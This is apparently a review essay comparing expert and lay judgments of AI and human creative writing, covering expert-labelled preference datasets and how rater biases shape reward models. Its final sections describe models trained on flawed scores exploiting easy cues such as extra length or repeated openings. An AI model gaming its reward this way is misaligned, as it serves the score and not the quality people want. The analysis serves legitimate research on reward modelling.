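One writer worried that she had mainly looked for readability and might have picked the easier passage over the more original one. Her remark suggests that experts don't always apply the standards they profess when choosing between two short extracts.

Several writers responded that the value of writing lies in the process rather than the finished text. One described writing as a way of seeing and thinking, and said that using AI removes what the writer gains from it. That may be right, but a blind comparison of finished texts can't measure what the writer gains.

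### Readers who want different things

Earlier studies had produced conflicting results. In 2024, Porter and Machery found that ordinary readers preferred AI-generated poems to poems by famous poets, including Shakespeare. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues object that 90 per cent of those readers seldom read poetry. In another 2024 experiment, critics ranked the novelist Patricio Pron's work well above GPT-4's.

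Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that such studies conflict mainly because their readers value different things. They combined five datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, vocabulary range and how much the mood varies.

In their basic model, a reader multiplies each feature's score by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose story X scores 8 for readability and 3 for variety of rhythm, while story Y scores 4 and 7. A reader who gives readability a weight of 0.7 and rhythm a weight of 0.3 values X at 6.5 and Y at 4.9. A reader with the weights reversed values X at 4.5 and Y at 6.1. These two readers would disagree because their tastes differ, not because of noise in their judgments.

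To estimate what mattered to real readers, Marco and colleagues trained a separate program on each reader's scores to predict which of two stories the reader had rated higher. Each program used the differences between the two stories' features, and could combine them in more complicated ways than simple addition. Marco and colleagues then grouped readers for whom the same features had been most useful in making the predictions.

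The readers fell into two groups. For the first, mostly lay readers, the most useful features were readability, sentence structure and range of vocabulary. For the second, mostly critics and professional writers, they were variety of themes, rhythm, rhetoric and changes in mood. Literature students appeared in both groups. The grouping method largely separated experts from other readers, even though it had no information about anyone's profession.

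However, this division may be partly due to the groups reading different texts. In one study, business students compared a small model's writing with that of ordinary writers and chose the AI writing 58 per cent of the time. Experts who compared models' writing with stories from the *New Yorker* chose the AI writing 2 per cent of the time. The experts were more demanding, but the human writers they read were also much better. A feature can also help predict a person's preferences only if it varies among the stories they have read, so two groups with identical tastes might seem to care about different things because they read different stories.

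Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both groups the same pairs. Their results on the prompted models therefore support the main claim of *The Reader is the Metric*, that a study's conclusion about AI writing can depend on who its readers are. They also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. A result so close to even could occur because many readers had no real preference or because two groups had opposite tastes.

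### Telling readers that a machine wrote it

Outside an experiment, readers often know or suspect who wrote a text. In 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans told some people that a piece of creative writing was by an AI model and others that it was by a person. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2 per cent on average, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works. *Art-ificial Intelligence*, an early version of the research, had found that the label had a negative effect on emotional poems but no meaningful effect on short stories.

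*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for the AI label in a smaller experiment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two stories of about 200 words, and each of 254 participants read one. Some read that the author was "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", some that it was Claude, and the rest saw no author's name. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label.

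The gap between the two labels is small, about 0.14 standard deviations. With so few participants, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a penalty of 0.64 points to a bonus of 0.24. The 6.2 per cent reduction that Raj and colleagues found would be 0.29 points from 4.72, well within that range, so the experiment doesn't contradict their finding but is too small to detect an effect of that size.

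The label had a much larger effect on how much work people thought the story took. They typically estimated 148 minutes with the human label and 6 minutes with the AI label. Among people who saw the AI label, those who gave longer estimates also enjoyed the story more, with a correlation of .37. Todasco and Cesare take this as evidence that readers use effort as a sign of quality, but people who enjoyed a story may have assumed afterwards that it took longer to write. Similarly, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* attributes the lower ratings to a loss of perceived authenticity, but a reader who dislikes a story for some other reason may also call it inauthentic.

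Participants with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story labelled as Claude's than one labelled as J. Taylor's, while those with a high opinion showed no such difference. The researchers excluded another 43 people from the analysis because they had forgotten or misread the label by the end. Readers browsing online might miss a label at least as often, which would make its effect smaller in practice.

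Both teams used general participants, so their experiments can't show whether professional writers are less affected by labels. Hume's true judge would ignore the label, but wine students who knew more than most drinkers still rated a Bordeaux higher when they thought it was a grand cru. The MFA readers may also have stronger opinions about AI than most people, since several of them think it threatens their careers. Researchers could test this by giving professional and lay readers the same passages with randomly assigned labels, some of them false.

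### Three explanations of the gap

MFA readers may have preferred human writing to prompted AI because they noticed more. Their reasons partly support this. These experts wrote 126 words on average, compared with 79 for lay judges, and more often quoted particular lines. Two of them independently praised the same comparison with an enamel-blue pot in an imitation of Cheryl Strayed. Lay judges more often said that a passage flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. But the experts earned $75 or more for ten comparisons, while the general readers in the larger study earned about $15 an hour, so some of the extra detail may reflect pay. People can also give sophisticated reasons for a choice they made on simpler grounds.

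The style question gives a better indication, because readers had the author's real passage for comparison. General readers chose the fine-tuned models' passages 80 per cent of the time and experts 74 per cent, so if those models really did come closer to the authors' styles, general readers noticed it at least as well as experts. But general readers saw no difference between the human passages and those from prompted models, while experts saw a clear one. Perhaps both groups can recognise a strong resemblance but only experts can recognise a weaker one, which is roughly what Hume meant by delicacy.

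A second possibility is that the experts share a professional fashion. All but one of the 28 had an MFA or were studying for one, they were between 25 and 35, and they all lived in the United States. They had also written the human passages, so they were comparing AI writing with work by people with similar training. One said that AI's homogenising voice was no different from that of American MFA programmes, and another said students arrive having read the same books. When two experts criticised an imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much, they may have noticed a real fault, or they may have been applying "show, don't tell", a rule that American writing programmes taught for decades, and the experts' high agreement is consistent with either explanation.

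Marco and colleagues' group of expert readers also included critics, editors and literary agents, which is slight evidence that the experts' preferences aren't just a fashion among MFA graduates. These readers could still share a wider literary fashion.

The experts may instead have recognised AI writing and marked it down. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages, 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. The experts' dislike of the AI passages disappeared when fine-tuning removed the features that Pangram detects. Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that the odds of an MFA reader choosing a passage on style were 6.3 times lower at the highest detection score than at the lowest.

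The factor of 6.3 largely repeats the finding that experts preferred the human passages. It is almost exactly the inverse of the odds ratio of 0.16 in the table, because the detector flagged nearly all the prompted passages and no human ones, so a high score meant little more than that a prompted model had written the passage. The score also doesn't show why experts preferred the human passages. The density of clichés accounted for 16 per cent of the link between the score and the experts' choices, and a reader can dislike a cliché because it is stale, without suspecting that a machine wrote it.

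It is also unclear whether a writing degree helps people recognise AI writing. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested whether people could tell human from AI non-fiction articles. The majority vote of five frequent users of AI writing tools was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Four people with little experience of using AI for writing did hardly better than chance, although one was a writer and another an author and copywriter. The researchers had chosen most of the five for their success in a trial, so frequent users in general may be less accurate. But the results suggest that this skill comes more from using AI than from literary work.

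Fine-tuning on good books may remove real faults, teach the model to write in the way the profession admires, or make the AI harder to recognise. Each of these would lead experts to like fine-tuned AI better, so the reversal isn't evidence for one explanation over the others. The remaining gap between general and MFA readers is slightly more informative. Before fine-tuning, general readers chose AI for quality 30 percentage points more often than MFA readers did, and afterwards 12 points more often. Recognition is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap unless the experts could spot signs of AI that the detector missed.

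To test whether experts mark passages down because they recognise AI writing, researchers could change a character's name to Emily or Sarah in a passage written by a person. Russell and colleagues found one of these names in 63 per cent of GPT-4o's articles and 70 per cent of Claude's. The change wouldn't make the passage worse, so if experts marked it down, they would be reacting to its apparent source. Researchers could also ask how often each reader uses AI. If recognition explains the gap between MFA and general readers, general readers who use AI heavily should judge the prompted passages much as the MFA readers did, and MFA readers who never use AI should not.

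Testing whether the MFA readers' choices reflect fashion would require experts with different training, such as editors of crime or romance novels and critics from countries without MFA programmes. If these experts chose the same passages as the MFA readers, a fashion taught in MFA programmes would be a poor explanation. Fashion would seem much more likely if members of each profession agreed with one another but not with the other professions.

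Researchers could test whether experts notice more than lay readers by adding an unambiguous mistake to a published passage, such as a first-person narrator describing something he couldn't have seen. They could then ask experts and lay readers which version contains the mistake. If the experts did better, that would show that they notice more, but not that this explains their preferences.

Hume's method with a doubtful critic suggests a way to connect the two. Researchers could show general readers the experts' reasons for their choices on some pairs, then test the readers on new pairs without reasons. Readers who had learned to notice more should agree with the experts more often and find more planted mistakes. If they agreed more often but found no more mistakes, they might only have learned what experts like.

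## Preference datasets labelled by writers and designers

Chakrabarty and colleagues asked trained writers to choose between passages to compare people with machines. Other researchers collect such choices as preference data, to train AI models or test whether they can recognise good work. Several groups have published datasets labelled by writers, designers or film specialists, and describe how they found the experts and which choices they kept.

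### Eighteen hundred pairs of AI writing

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes WritingPreferenceBench, a test with 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese texts. AI models wrote all the texts, which cover 51 genres, from fairy tales to product manuals. Two creative-writing instructors outlined the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts, and 20 models each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic filter then removed about 15 per cent of the responses for serious errors or for ignoring the prompt.

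Eleven annotators hired through a professional annotation service scored the rest, four in English and seven in Chinese. To qualify, they wrote critiques of sample texts and answered questions about genres. They then trained for eight hours, learning the scoring guide, practising on 50 examples with agreed scores, and discussing their disagreements as a group. A score of 3 meant original and publishable, 2 competent but predictable, 1 formulaic, and 0 fundamentally flawed.

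A pair entered the dataset only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths did not differ too much. These rules are loose enough that random scoring would often satisfy the first two. If three people gave every text a random score from 0 to 3, at least two would prefer the same text in 63 per cent of pairs, and in 35 per cent their average scores would also differ by at least one point in that direction. The annotators were probably not guessing, since the preferred English texts averaged 2.9 out of 3. But Ying and colleagues did not publish the annotators' agreement at the end of training, which they had measured, so readers cannot tell what score would match a human expert's.

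The two texts in each pair reportedly match in length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts cause much of this difference, as the medians are 962 and 792. Even so, a model that always chose the longer text might beat chance, and its score would be a useful baseline.

The pairs are also meant to differ only in taste, such as originality and style. But the scoring guide gives a 1 to texts with awkward wording, or even in the wrong language, and the rejected Chinese texts have a median score of 1. Some pairs may therefore test whether a model can spot an obvious fault.

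### How the models scored

Four conventional reward models, which give each text a single number, picked the annotators' choice 52.7 per cent of the time on average. Ying and colleagues conclude that such models have learned to detect errors rather than quality. But the average combines dissimilar models. One reached 62.6 per cent in English, which guessing would almost never produce on 1,200 pairs, while another, AceMath, was built to judge mathematics. AceMath and a third model have identical English scores in seven of the eight broad groups of genres, which is almost certainly a copying mistake and makes the average uncertain.

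Three other reward models write out their reasoning before they choose. The best of them matched the annotators on 81.8 per cent of English pairs and 73.3 per cent of Chinese ones. Ying and colleagues compare the 81.8 per cent, one model's score in its better language, with 52.7 per cent, the average of the four conventional models across both languages. A fairer comparison would use the three reasoning models' average across both languages, which is 64.5 per cent. The weakest of the three scored only 50.3 per cent in Chinese, so reasoning alone can't explain the best model's score.

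Fourteen general-purpose AI models asked to judge the pairs averaged 53.9 per cent, little better than the conventional reward models. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, later tested other models on 526 of the pairs. GPT-5.2 matched the annotators 53 per cent of the time, or 57 per cent when it had a scoring guide. Qwen3-32B reached 64 per cent with or without the guide.

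Ying and colleagues also treat large swings in models' scores between genres as a sign that the models rely on tricks that work only in some genres, and cite AceMath's 18.2 per cent on Chinese poetry. But 18.2 per cent is two right out of 11, and nearly all the other models' scores on Chinese poetry are also multiples of one eleventh. With only 11 pairs, a model that guessed would get two or fewer right, or nine or more, about 7 per cent of the time.

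### Ten designers and four image models

In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), professional designers compared AI-made posters, logos, invitations and other graphics. For each of 720 briefs, four image models made one design each. The designers compared these two at a time, without knowing which model had made which, until they had ranked all four.

Ten designers took part, in two separate panels of five. One panel judged overall preference, mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typography. The other judged overall preference and how accurately each design's colours, layout and text followed the brief. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 briefs.

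Two designers on the same panel preferred the same design in about 58 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent expected by chance. (The 58 per cent is derived from their average rank correlation, a Kendall's tau of .15.) They agreed least about colour harmony (55 per cent) and most about whether the text matched the brief (61 per cent). Corrected for chance, their agreement is about .15, which is closer to the general readers' .08 on the quality of prompted AI fiction than to the MFA readers' .41. But the designers may have had a harder task, since four strong image models can produce designs of similar quality.

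For comparison, Zhu and colleagues calculated the same correlation for other groups and found .14 for ordinary people ranking kinds of sushi, .22 for people rating films, and .30 for people ranking photo-like AI images.

Designers also marked whether each image contained anything the brief hadn't called for. They agreed slightly less about this than about which design was better, even though the question sounds more factual. One designer reported a major intrusion in 3 per cent of images and another in 26 per cent.

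### The score a model could reach

Zhu and colleagues then tested nine existing AI systems, but not the largest commercial models. Three were scorers trained to predict how people rate images, and six were freely downloadable models that can take a brief and two designs as input. The nine systems agreed with the majority of the five designers 49.9% to 54.3% of the time.

A score of .543 is closer to human performance than the .741 ceiling given by Zhu and colleagues implies. That ceiling is the average share of a panel that sided with its majority, so each designer's own vote counts towards the majority she is supposed to predict. Five people tossing coins would score .69 on this measure. (Zhu and colleagues give .625 for random raters, but the probabilities in their appendix work out at .69.) If each designer is compared with the other four instead, counting a two-two tie as half right,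 the ceiling falls to .60.

A model could do better than that because it can learn what designers tend to like without having any one designer's quirks. Suppose every pair contains one design that each designer has a 70 per cent chance of choosing. Two designers would then agree 58 per cent of the time, as they actually did, and a model that always picked the favoured design would match the panel's majority about 84 per cent of the time. If designers are more evenly split on some pairs than on others, the limit is lower. The nine systems therefore do worse than a typical designer, and a typical designer does well below what may be possible for a model.

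Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model on the designers' choices, and it reached an accuracy of .611. They describe this as 13 points below the human ceiling, but it is about the rate at which one designer agrees with her colleagues. The score is probably slightly too high, because it comes from the best of several versions tested on the same validation data. The model was right on .602 of the pairs that split the panel three to two and only .653 of the unanimous pairs, though a model that had learned the designers' shared taste should do much better on the unanimous ones.

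### Agreement made by discarding disputes

In TASTE, 17 per cent of comparisons were unanimous, 36 per cent split four to one, and 47 per cent split three to two. Zhu and colleagues kept every comparison. The table shows how discarding the three-two splits would have changed the measured agreement, with five labellers choosing at random for comparison.

| | Two judges agree, all pairs | Two judges agree, after discarding 3–2 splits |
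|---|---|---|
| TASTE's designers | 58% | 73% |
| Five people tossing coins | 50% | 67% |

The designers' taste is the same in both columns, so a dataset that reports agreement only for the pairs it kept can make its experts appear to agree much more than they did. After filtering, even the coin-tossers appear to agree more than the real designers did before filtering.

If two experts label each pair and a third settles their disagreements, every pair is kept and given a winner, but the final labels don't show which pairs were disputed. If the two experts disagreed as often as the designers in TASTE, the third would decide about 42 per cent of the pairs.

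Test designers have a good reason to drop close calls, because a pair that divides experts evenly can't show whether a model is right. But close calls include the blameless differences in taste that Hume described. If half the annotators love spare prose and half love rich prose, a pair that contrasts the two will probably be dropped. Wu, who led a proposal for a test called TasteBench, concedes that such a filter may remove the most interesting cases.

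Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, tried out TasteBench on 250 pairs of images, brand designs, books and technical work. Three experts chose the better item in each pair, and at least 60 per cent had to agree. This rule could not exclude any pair, because at least two of three people choosing between two options will always agree. The experts were unanimous on 247 pairs because most pairs set good work against plainly bad work.

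The pairs were easy for the AI models too. All five that Wu and colleagues tested got every book, brand and technical pair right, and they scored 95 to 97 per cent overall. Bodington's vinegar axiom predicts this for very flawed items, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs were too easy. They also found that the better item was listed first in 96 per cent of the original pairs, so a program that always chose the first item would have scored 96 per cent. They shuffled the order before testing the models.

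Han, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AesRM*, made the choices easier in a different way, by pairing the best of four AI-made videos for each prompt with the worst and leaving out closer comparisons. Experts, several of them from Chinese art academies, compared the videos using 15 criteria such as lighting and shot composition. A reward model trained on these choices agreed with the experts on 69 per cent of about 2,500 test pairs, against 56 per cent for the best earlier scorer. The earlier scorers had not been trained on these experts' choices, so part of the gain may come from learning this group's standards.

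### Training annotators to agree

Eight hours of training should reduce noise in WritingPreferenceBench, because annotators who understand a scale the same way will use it more consistently. The violinists in Saitis and colleagues' experiment also agreed more once they were all judging richness from the same eight notes. But training can produce agreement by replacing the annotators' own standards with the scoring guide's. Under the fiction guide, annotators judge whether the author "shows" the story instead of "telling" it, the same rule the MFA readers may have been applying. Annotators who all apply this rule will agree, whether it is sound or just fashionable. Their verdicts, like those of Goldman's disciples, are then less independent than one would expect from the number of annotators.

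A scoring guide can also convey only what its writers can put into words. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested how well one language model could convey some 1,200 concepts to another. Some, such as a "comic voice", seemed likely to be beyond even much larger models. Yet people agreed moderately or strongly on 76 per cent of the concepts that were hard for the models. Experts may therefore share some standards that no guide captures, although readers who agree that a story has a comic voice can still disagree about whether that improves the story.

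### The missing second look

None of these four projects reports giving an expert the same pair twice.

| Dataset | Experts | Agreement between experts | AI agreement with experts | Same expert, same pair twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPreferenceBench | 11 | Not published | 42–82% | None reported |
| TASTE | 10, in two panels | 58% of pairs | 50–54%, or 61% after training | None reported |
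| AesRM | Several | No figure in the main text | 52–56%, or 69% after training | None reported |
| TasteBench pilot | 3 | Unanimous on 247 of 250 | 95–97% | No, only planned |

Researchers have tested whether AI judges change their choice when the order of a pair is reversed. Zhu and colleagues showed each pair to the six general models in both orders, and the models chose the same position both times for 44 to 87 per cent of pairs. Han and colleagues' two reward models changed their choice on 16 and 21 per cent of pairs when the videos swapped places. No such figures exist for the people whose choices serve as the right answers.

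Without them, nobody can tell whether TASTE's designers disagreed because of noise or split tastes. Zhu and colleagues think they can rule out split tastes by looking for cycles, in which the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They argue that rival camps would produce more cycles than chance, and they found fewer. But two camps needn't produce any. If three designers rank four designs A, B, C, D and the other two rank them D, C, B, A, the majority follows the larger camp's ranking. One designer was also in the pair that disagreed most on each of her panel's five criteria, which hints at a lasting difference in taste, though she may just have been careless.

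Each designer's choices for a given brief always fit a consistent ranking, but that only shows that she didn't contradict herself within a few minutes. A proper check would have been to have all ten designers repeat 100 pairs later. They earned about $90 an hour and spent roughly 24 seconds on each comparison, so this would have cost about $600.

### Whether these are Hume's judges

*Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026), a study of what people would pay for well-written AI text, claims in passing that training models on human feedback amounts to "industrializing Hume's standard". The claim depends on thousands of raters being experts, which Karim says they "presumably" are. Hume thought true judges were rare, so he would probably have doubted that thousands of raters qualified. WritingPreferenceBench and TASTE are a more favourable test of the idea because their organisers sought out experts.

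| Hume's quality | WritingPreferenceBench | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| Delicacy | Annotators critiqued sample texts | Designers showed portfolios |
| Practice | Experience in evaluating creative work | 4 to 10 years in the profession |
| Comparison | A questionnaire on eight groups of genres | Varied specialities and clients |
| Freedom from prejudice | No test of bias described | Designers didn't know which model made a design |
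| Good sense | The guide asks about structure and logic | Designers could see each brief's purpose |

The annotators, particularly the designers, meet Hume's criteria of practice and comparison better than his others. Neither project tested delicacy directly, for instance by planting a small flaw and seeing who noticed it. A good critique shows that an annotator can explain a judgment, and a good portfolio shows that a designer can make things clients will buy, but either could still miss details in other people's work. Hiding the image models' names removed one source of prejudice in TASTE, but it wouldn't stop a designer from always favouring, say, the more colourful image.

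Hume would also have disliked the working conditions, since he wanted critics to judge calmly and to look at important work more than once. A designer on the busier TASTE panel made up to 2,400 comparisons in about 16 hours spread over a week, an average of 24 seconds each, including the time to read the briefs. Flyers and social-media posts may not need long study, but judges at the California State Fair could have defended tasting 150 wines a day in a similar way.

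Karim suggests that if training had given models a universal standard of taste, users should agree about the results. In an online experiment, 117 AI users rated text from four models and then chose one. Those told to choose for beauty favoured concise writing, while those choosing for their own use favoured originality and good prose. This is weak evidence against Hume, because he never expected ordinary readers to agree without training. It also shows little about whether the raters whose preferences trained the models were true judges. A developer would have to test the raters to find out, and then keep those who passed even when they disagreed.

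## What judges' errors do to a model trained on their choices

Testing raters takes time and money, so a developer needs to know which errors do lasting damage. Random errors are fairly harmless because they weaken what a reward model learns without reversing it. A bias that most raters share, such as a preference for long stories, is worse because the reward model learns it too, and the model that writes the stories then learns to make them longer.

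### From choices to scores

In the Bradley-Terry model, every story has a score, and the chance that a reader picks story A over story B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. Equal scores give a probability of .50, a gap of 1 gives .73, and a gap of 2 gives .88. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from readers' choices. If readers pick A 80 per cent of the time, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4, and the gap is the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39. Adding ten points to every story's score doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps.

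Developers fit a reward model by making the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The model may see each pair only once, so it has to learn from what many pairs have in common. If raters tend to pick stories with lively dialogue, the model learns to give such stories higher scores. The formula treats all the raters as one judge with one set of scores and attributes any variation those scores don't explain to chance.

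### Random mistakes

Suppose readers would choose story A over story B 80 per cent of the time, but one label in five flips at random because people misclick or mix up the stories. Out of 100 labels, A keeps 64 of its 80 and gains 4 of B's 20, for a total of 68. The reward model learns a gap of 0.75 between the stories' scores instead of 1.39. A still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below one half.

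The developer can solve this problem by collecting more labels. Because 68 per cent is closer to an even split than 80 per cent is, the developer needs nearly four times as many labels to be equally sure that A is the better-liked story.

Random flips also shrink large gaps more than small ones. A story that readers would choose over a reference story 99 per cent of the time has a true gap of 4.60, but with one label in five flipped it wins only 79 per cent of the time, a gap of 1.35. The reward model will still rank this story above A but will greatly underestimate the difference. A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for this shrinkage.

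Flipped labels preserve the reward model's ranking only if the flips are spread evenly across stories. Suppose tired raters skim long stories, so that 30 per cent of their labels flip on those and none on short ones. A long story that should beat the reference 80 per cent of the time now beats it 62 per cent of the time, while a short story that should win 70 per cent of the time still does. The reward model will therefore rank the short story higher, even if the developer buys more labels from the same tired raters.

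Noise in the test labels also makes good reward models look mediocre. If every test pair were like A and B, a model that always picked the better-liked story would match only 68 per cent of the labels.

### A liking that every judge shares

To represent a shared bias, add a term for the cue:

score = quality + weight × cue

Suppose raters unknowingly add 0.4 to a story's score for every 100 words of length. Story A is better than story B by 0.5, so unbiased readers would choose it 62 per cent of the time. But B is 300 words longer, which adds 1.2 to its score. A now trails by 0.7 and wins only 33 per cent of the time. With 100 labels, A's share will usually fall between 24 and 42 per cent. With 10,000, it will usually fall between 32 and 34 per cent, so the extra labels make the developer much more confident that the worse story is better.

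If a developer suspects that judges favor longer stories, it can estimate how much length affects their votes and then score every story as if all were equally long. But longer stories may be better on average, in which case the correction would remove some of the credit they deserve. A safer way to estimate the effect is to pad randomly chosen stories with sentences that add nothing and see how much their share of the votes rises. These methods don't help with a cue that nobody has thought of, and some cues, such as ornament, are much harder to measure than length.

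A reward model can also pick up a cue that its raters ignored. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an expert who compared two sets of short advertisements for a product called Tips. She preferred the second set mainly because the first left out the product's name and ran over the length limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred the second set, but it praised the emoji and the neat labels and missed all four of her points. A larger model, o3, made the same choice and found three of the four, but a test that counts only choices would score the two models equally.

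Wang and colleagues' remedy is to collect the raters' reasons as well as their choices, and to reward a model only when it gets both right. With this training, the share of human reasons that their model recovered rose from 25 to 37 per cent. They also report a 7 per cent gain on creative-writing tasks when they used this model to train another. But the method depends on raters stating their real reasons, and a rater who chose a story because it was longer is unlikely to write that down.

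### Raters who prefer the typical

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that preference data in general share a bias towards typical writing. Raters favour it even when it is no better, they argue, because people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They measured how typical a response is by the probability that a base model (one trained only to predict text) gives it, and modelled the reward as true quality plus α times the logarithm of that probability.

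They estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated AI answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs, the two answers to a request had the same correctness rating, but the more typical one still tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other would be preferred about 59 per cent of the time.

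That is a clear effect, but equally correct answers aren't always equally good. A well-organised answer is more helpful than a muddled one with the same facts, and it is probably also easier to predict, so some of α may reflect real quality. Zhang and colleagues also checked four preference datasets against five base models. The preferred response was the more typical one 54 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. These figures don't control for correctness, and in one of the four datasets the rater was GPT-4.

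The next step in the argument is mathematical. Developers usually train a model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from the model they started with. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best the trained model can do is to give each response a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(reward ÷ β)

Put the typicality term into the reward, and this becomes

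(starting probability)^γ × e^(quality ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely responses to likely ones. The table shows this for three openings of equal quality.

| Opening | Starting model | γ = 2 | γ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual one | 60% | 78% | 98.5% |
| A less usual one | 30% | 20% | 1.5% |
| A rare one | 10% | 2% | 0.002% |

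A modest preference for the typical can thus become near-total repetition, because typicality determines the choice between equally good responses. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about cars, it told the same one, about a fork in the road, every time. The table illustrates this mechanism but doesn't show its real strength. The researchers estimated α from the average probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole response, so the estimate of 0.57 can't be used in it directly.

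There is also some doubt about when the sameness sets in. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two families of small open models write stories at each stage of their training, and measured how predictable the stories were to an unrelated base model. Nearly all the change came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. By then, one family's stories were 24.9 per cent less surprising than at the start and the other's 9.2 per cent. After preference training, the figures were 24.0 and 7.0. The stories did become more predictable to each family's own final model after preference training, so that stage seems to have strengthened a house style.

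Other researchers disagree about the cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that found the opposite order: variety survived the imitation stage and fell during preference training. Some of that evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, where giving the same answer every time may not be a fault. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to training models to follow instructions. In its tests, models asked to choose evenly among several options named the same one in over 94 per cent of replies. Typicality bias is probably one of several causes.

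This bias may also be weaker in expert raters. The MFA readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment rejected the prompted models' prose, including its clichés, while general readers slightly preferred it. But nobody seems to have estimated α for professional writers, who could be biased towards whatever is typical of good magazines.

### Training against a flawed score

A writer usually finds it harder to improve a story than to lengthen it. If raters add 0.4 points for every 100 words, then 250 extra words raise the score as much as a whole point of quality. Training does not favour the harder way, so the model moves towards whichever cue is easiest to produce.

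In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write fiction that an AI judge scored against a fixed list of criteria. The reward climbed steadily to near its maximum, but the share of comparisons that the model won against its original version fluctuated without consistent improvement. The researchers then had the judge compare stories in pairs and apply a new criterion every 100 steps, with half the weight on the newest. The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred its stories to the original's 70.5 per cent of the time. Changing the criteria gives the model less to gain from exploiting a cue, though it would not help against a bias that affects how the judge applies every criterion.

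The usual test of a reward model reveals little of this, because it uses existing pairs. *LitBench* (2025) describes a Bradley-Terry model trained on Reddit users' votes for each other's stories. It agreed with the votes on 78 per cent of held-out pairs. On new stories written by AI, people chose the story it scored higher 57 per cent of the time and the other story 41 per cent. The new pairs may have been closer in quality, but the reward model has to score AI stories when it is used for training.

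Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested directly whether more accurate judges train better models. They trained a large AI judge on Reddit votes, used its choices to train smaller judges, and used those to train models that write stories. Small judges that reasoned before choosing matched the large judge more often than those that answered immediately, but in seven of eight comparisons the large judge gave higher ratings to the story models trained by the judges that answered immediately. In another test, a judge that was right 79.2 per cent of the time trained a better story model than a later version of itself that was right 82.3 per cent of the time.

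"Better" here means better according to the large judge, which relies only on Reddit votes. When the researchers asked a different AI judge to compare the two kinds of writer, it split 42 to 38. So the experiment can't show which method produces stories that people would like more, but it shows that accuracy on a fixed test is a poor way to choose a judge for training.

In one of the highly rated runs, 94 per cent of the stories opened with the same line. Raters who see only two stories at a time can't object to the repetition. An expert who prefers that line may be right each time, but training on those choices produces a model that nobody would want to read twice. To catch the problem, a developer has to show raters a batch of stories from each model and ask which batch they prefer.

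Developers can also slow the damage by stopping training early or by penalising the model more for moving away from its starting point, though in Raychev and colleagues' experiments the weakest penalty gave the highest ratings. A more direct safeguard is to have the experts judge the trained model's own output. For *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), nine professional writers ranked 100 sets of three AI drafts, and the researchers checked whether the writers agreed with the reward model more often when its scores were further apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model, experts should choose the higher-scoring of two drafts about 80 per cent of the time when the scores differ by 1.39. If they stop doing so as training continues, the reward model no longer measures what they like.

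### Split tastes

Two hypothetical panels judge a spare story, A, against an ornate one, B. On the first panel, every judge finds the choice hard and picks A 60 per cent of the time. On the second, 60 per cent of the judges always pick A and the rest always pick B.

| | Every judge undecided | Two camps |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for A | 60% | 60% |
| Two different judges agree | 52% | 52% |
| One judge agrees with himself on a repeat | 52% | 100% |

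The 52 per cent is the chance that both choices are A (.6 × .6) plus the chance that both are B (.4 × .4). A reward model fitted to either panel would learn the same gap, 0.41. Asking the same judges about the pair again would reveal the difference between the panels, but asking more judges would not.

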